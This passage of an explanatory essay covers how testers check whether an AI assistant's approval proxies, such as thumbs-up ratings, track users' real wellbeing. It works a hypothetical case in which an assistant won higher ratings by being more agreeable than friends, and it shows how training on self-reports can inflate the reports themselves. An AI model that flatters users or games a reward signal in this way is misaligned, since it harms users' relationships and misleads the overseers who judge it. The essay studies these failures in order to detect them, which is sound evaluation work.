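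If people really feel better, a hedonist will count the adaptation as a gain, but someone who holds an objective-list theory may not. A tester can avoid part of this dispute by measuring feelings, abilities and expectations separately. One way to learn about expectations is to let people experience the alternative. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely during two weeks without AI, and few could have reported this difference while they were using it every day.

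### Checks that separate the causes

The tester now needs evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of the proxy or the survey. Relatives and friends can provide some, although they can't replace the person's own report. Schneider and Schimmack (2009) combined many studies and found a correlation of only about 0.4 between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and ratings by those who knew them. But a flatmate can see whether someone still goes out, eats and sleeps. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention families who watched relatives withdraw and lose sleep during weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot. Friends have their own biases and may resent the assistant. The tester needs the user's consent to contact friends or relatives and should ask the user for their names before the product changes.

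Records of sleep, sick leave or meetings with friends are harder for a charming assistant to influence than opinions, though they are often incomplete. Calibration questions show whether people have begun to use the rating scale differently. Interviews are slow and cover few people, but they are the best way to learn about something the questionnaires left out.

The result should determine whether the developer repairs, reweights, caps or drops the proxy. Repairing it means measuring it differently, for example by collecting ratings a week later. Reweighting it means changing how much it counts in the score relative to other measures. Capping it means no longer rewarding increases above a certain level, and dropping it means no longer using it as a target.

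| Check | What the tester finds | Most likely explanation | What to do with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed questions | Ratings are high after a session but low a week later, and the later ones agree with life satisfaction | The proxy records a passing mood | Repair it by collecting it later |
| Delayed questions | Life satisfaction dips after a demanding conversation and is above the comparison group's a month later | The early reports were temporary | Keep it, and judge releases on the later reports |
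| Relatives or friends | They describe withdrawal or lost sleep, though the user reports a good life | The system has influenced the reports, or the user has adapted | Cap it at its old level and investigate |
| Behaviour and health records | Sleep and social contact get worse as the proxy rises | The proxy rewards harm, whatever people report | Drop it |
| Behaviour and health records | Skills or income improve with the proxy while reports stay level | Adaptation, or a good that the survey gives little weight | Reweight it beside the reports |
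| Records or reports by level of use | People do better with moderate use and worse with heavy use | The relationship bends | Cap it where the benefit ends |
| Calibration questions | Ratings of identical items fall as much as life satisfaction does | People use the scale differently | Keep it, and correct the reports |
| Interviews | People value a gain that the survey missed, and still do after trying life without it | The two measures cover different goods | Reweight it and add a question |
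| Interviews | People wish they had used the product less | The proxy records habit or compulsion | Drop it |

One finding is seldom enough to decide whether the proxy or the reports are wrong. For example, if friends report that a user has withdrawn, but records show that the user sees other people more often than before, the friends may only know that the user sees less of them.

### A worked case

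Suppose a developer trains its assistant on thumbs-up clicks and compares the new version with an unchanged one, using 6,300 survey respondents in each group. After three months, ratings are 0.20 SD higher with the new version. Life satisfaction is the same in both groups, but satisfaction with friendships is 0.10 SD lower with the new version, with a margin of error of 0.035 SD.

The fall could mean that the assistant is harming friendships, that it has changed how people answer, or that people have given up time with friends for something they value more.

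The tester starts with the calibration questions. Both groups rate the darkness of grey circles alike, so they still use numbers the same way. The survey also described a fictional friend who listens well but sometimes disagrees. Users of the new version rated her 0.06 SD lower, so their standards for friends have apparently risen. Subtracting that 0.06 SD from the fall in satisfaction leaves 0.04 SD, with a margin of about 0.05 if the errors in the two figures are unrelated. On these numbers alone, the friendships themselves may not have changed.

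Correcting the 0.06 away would be a mistake, because a rise in standards that the assistant caused is one of its effects, and people who think less of the same friend may treat that friend worse. The tester therefore looks at behaviour. Users of the new version saw friends on 1.9 days in the past week, compared with 2.0 in the frozen group (interval for the difference −0.16 to −0.04). Users had also named a close friend before the release. About 1,000 of these friends answered in each group, and friends of users with the new version rated their contact with the user 0.10 SD lower (interval −0.19 to −0.01).

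The remaining possibility is that people prefer to see less of their friends. In interviews, a few users say they have less time for friends because they are taking a course the assistant helped them choose, and they are happy with that. Most say the assistant is easier to talk to because it never argues, but they wish they had not drifted away from their friends.

The ratings are wrong here, because the assistant earned them partly by being more agreeable than a friend would be. The developer withdraws the release and stops using thumbs-ups as a reward in conversations about personal matters. It can keep using them for programming and factual questions, where independent checks show that users give a thumbs-up to correct answers. If most of the interviews had been like those about the course, reweighting would have been better.

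### Should reported wellbeing become the objective?

If reports expose faults in a proxy, a developer might want to train on the reports instead. Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider should offer users at least one optional mode that it optimises for their long-term wellbeing rather than their approval of the next answer. Days or weeks after a conversation, volunteers would answer questions about, for instance, regret or progress towards their goals. The developer would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only where it had validated them.

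Such answers are scarce and noisy. If one style of reply raised life satisfaction by 0.01 SD three months later, few developers could survey enough people to detect it. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest other training signals as well. The cheapest scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user consider another person's point of view. A more expensive one uses a model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their known outcomes. Only the last uses people's actual outcomes directly, while the others are still proxies and can fail under optimisation.

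Ruan and colleagues propose a broader set of "flourishing metrics", which cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing and combine surveys with behavioural and administrative data. A large gain on one dimension could not make up for an unacceptable loss on another, which would rule out some of the trade-offs that a single score permits. They want flourishing to become a "governing objective function" for AI, but they deny that their framework is a ready-made reward function. So far it is a proposal about what to evaluate. Nobody has tested it in a field trial, and its weights are not based on data.

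The best argument for these proposals is that developers already optimise for engagement and quick approval. Those targets also shape people's lives in the long run, and hardly anyone checks how.

Critics call training for wellbeing paternalistic because the company has to decide what wellbeing is and may end up with an assistant that lectures people. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode and the assistant's role, see brief reasons when it disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their reply answers the objection for users who know what they are choosing. It addresses less well the concern of Sharma and colleagues that an assistant may disempower users by replacing their value judgements with its own, even if it is meant to help.

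Users may also dislike the result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, although they exchanged about as many messages with each. A company that judged a wellbeing mode by user ratings would probably soon make it more flattering.

Following people for months after they discuss a divorce or an illness produces very sensitive data. Anderson and colleagues agree, and would collect as little as possible, only from people who opt in. But this makes the sample less representative, since people who opt in may be more trusting or more contented than those who don't. Outside researchers can do some checks without being given the conversations. In an Anthropic pilot, three external institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage through a tool meant to preserve privacy. Outside researchers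 would also need surveys, because usage data alone can't show how people's lives are going.

**Loss of the independent check.** Anderson and colleagues discuss the other two objections but not this one, which is the most serious for a tester. Once a developer trains on an answer, a rise in that answer no longer shows that people are better off. The obvious reply is to train on one question and hold out another, for example by training on regret and keeping life satisfaction for the final check. That works only if the errors in the two answers are unrelated. Suppose training raises the first answer by 0.30 SD, of which 0.10 is a real improvement and 0.20 comes from making people answer more cheerfully. If 60% of that cheerfulness carries over to the held-out question, it rises by

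0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22.

Only a third of the gain is real, but answers to the held-out question make almost three-quarters of it look real. A developer that trains on any kind of self-report therefore needs a final check that doesn't rely on self-report, such as friends' accounts, records of behaviour, or tests of what users can do without the assistant. Until it has one, the developer should use reported wellbeing to decide which releases to keep, but leave it out of the reward.
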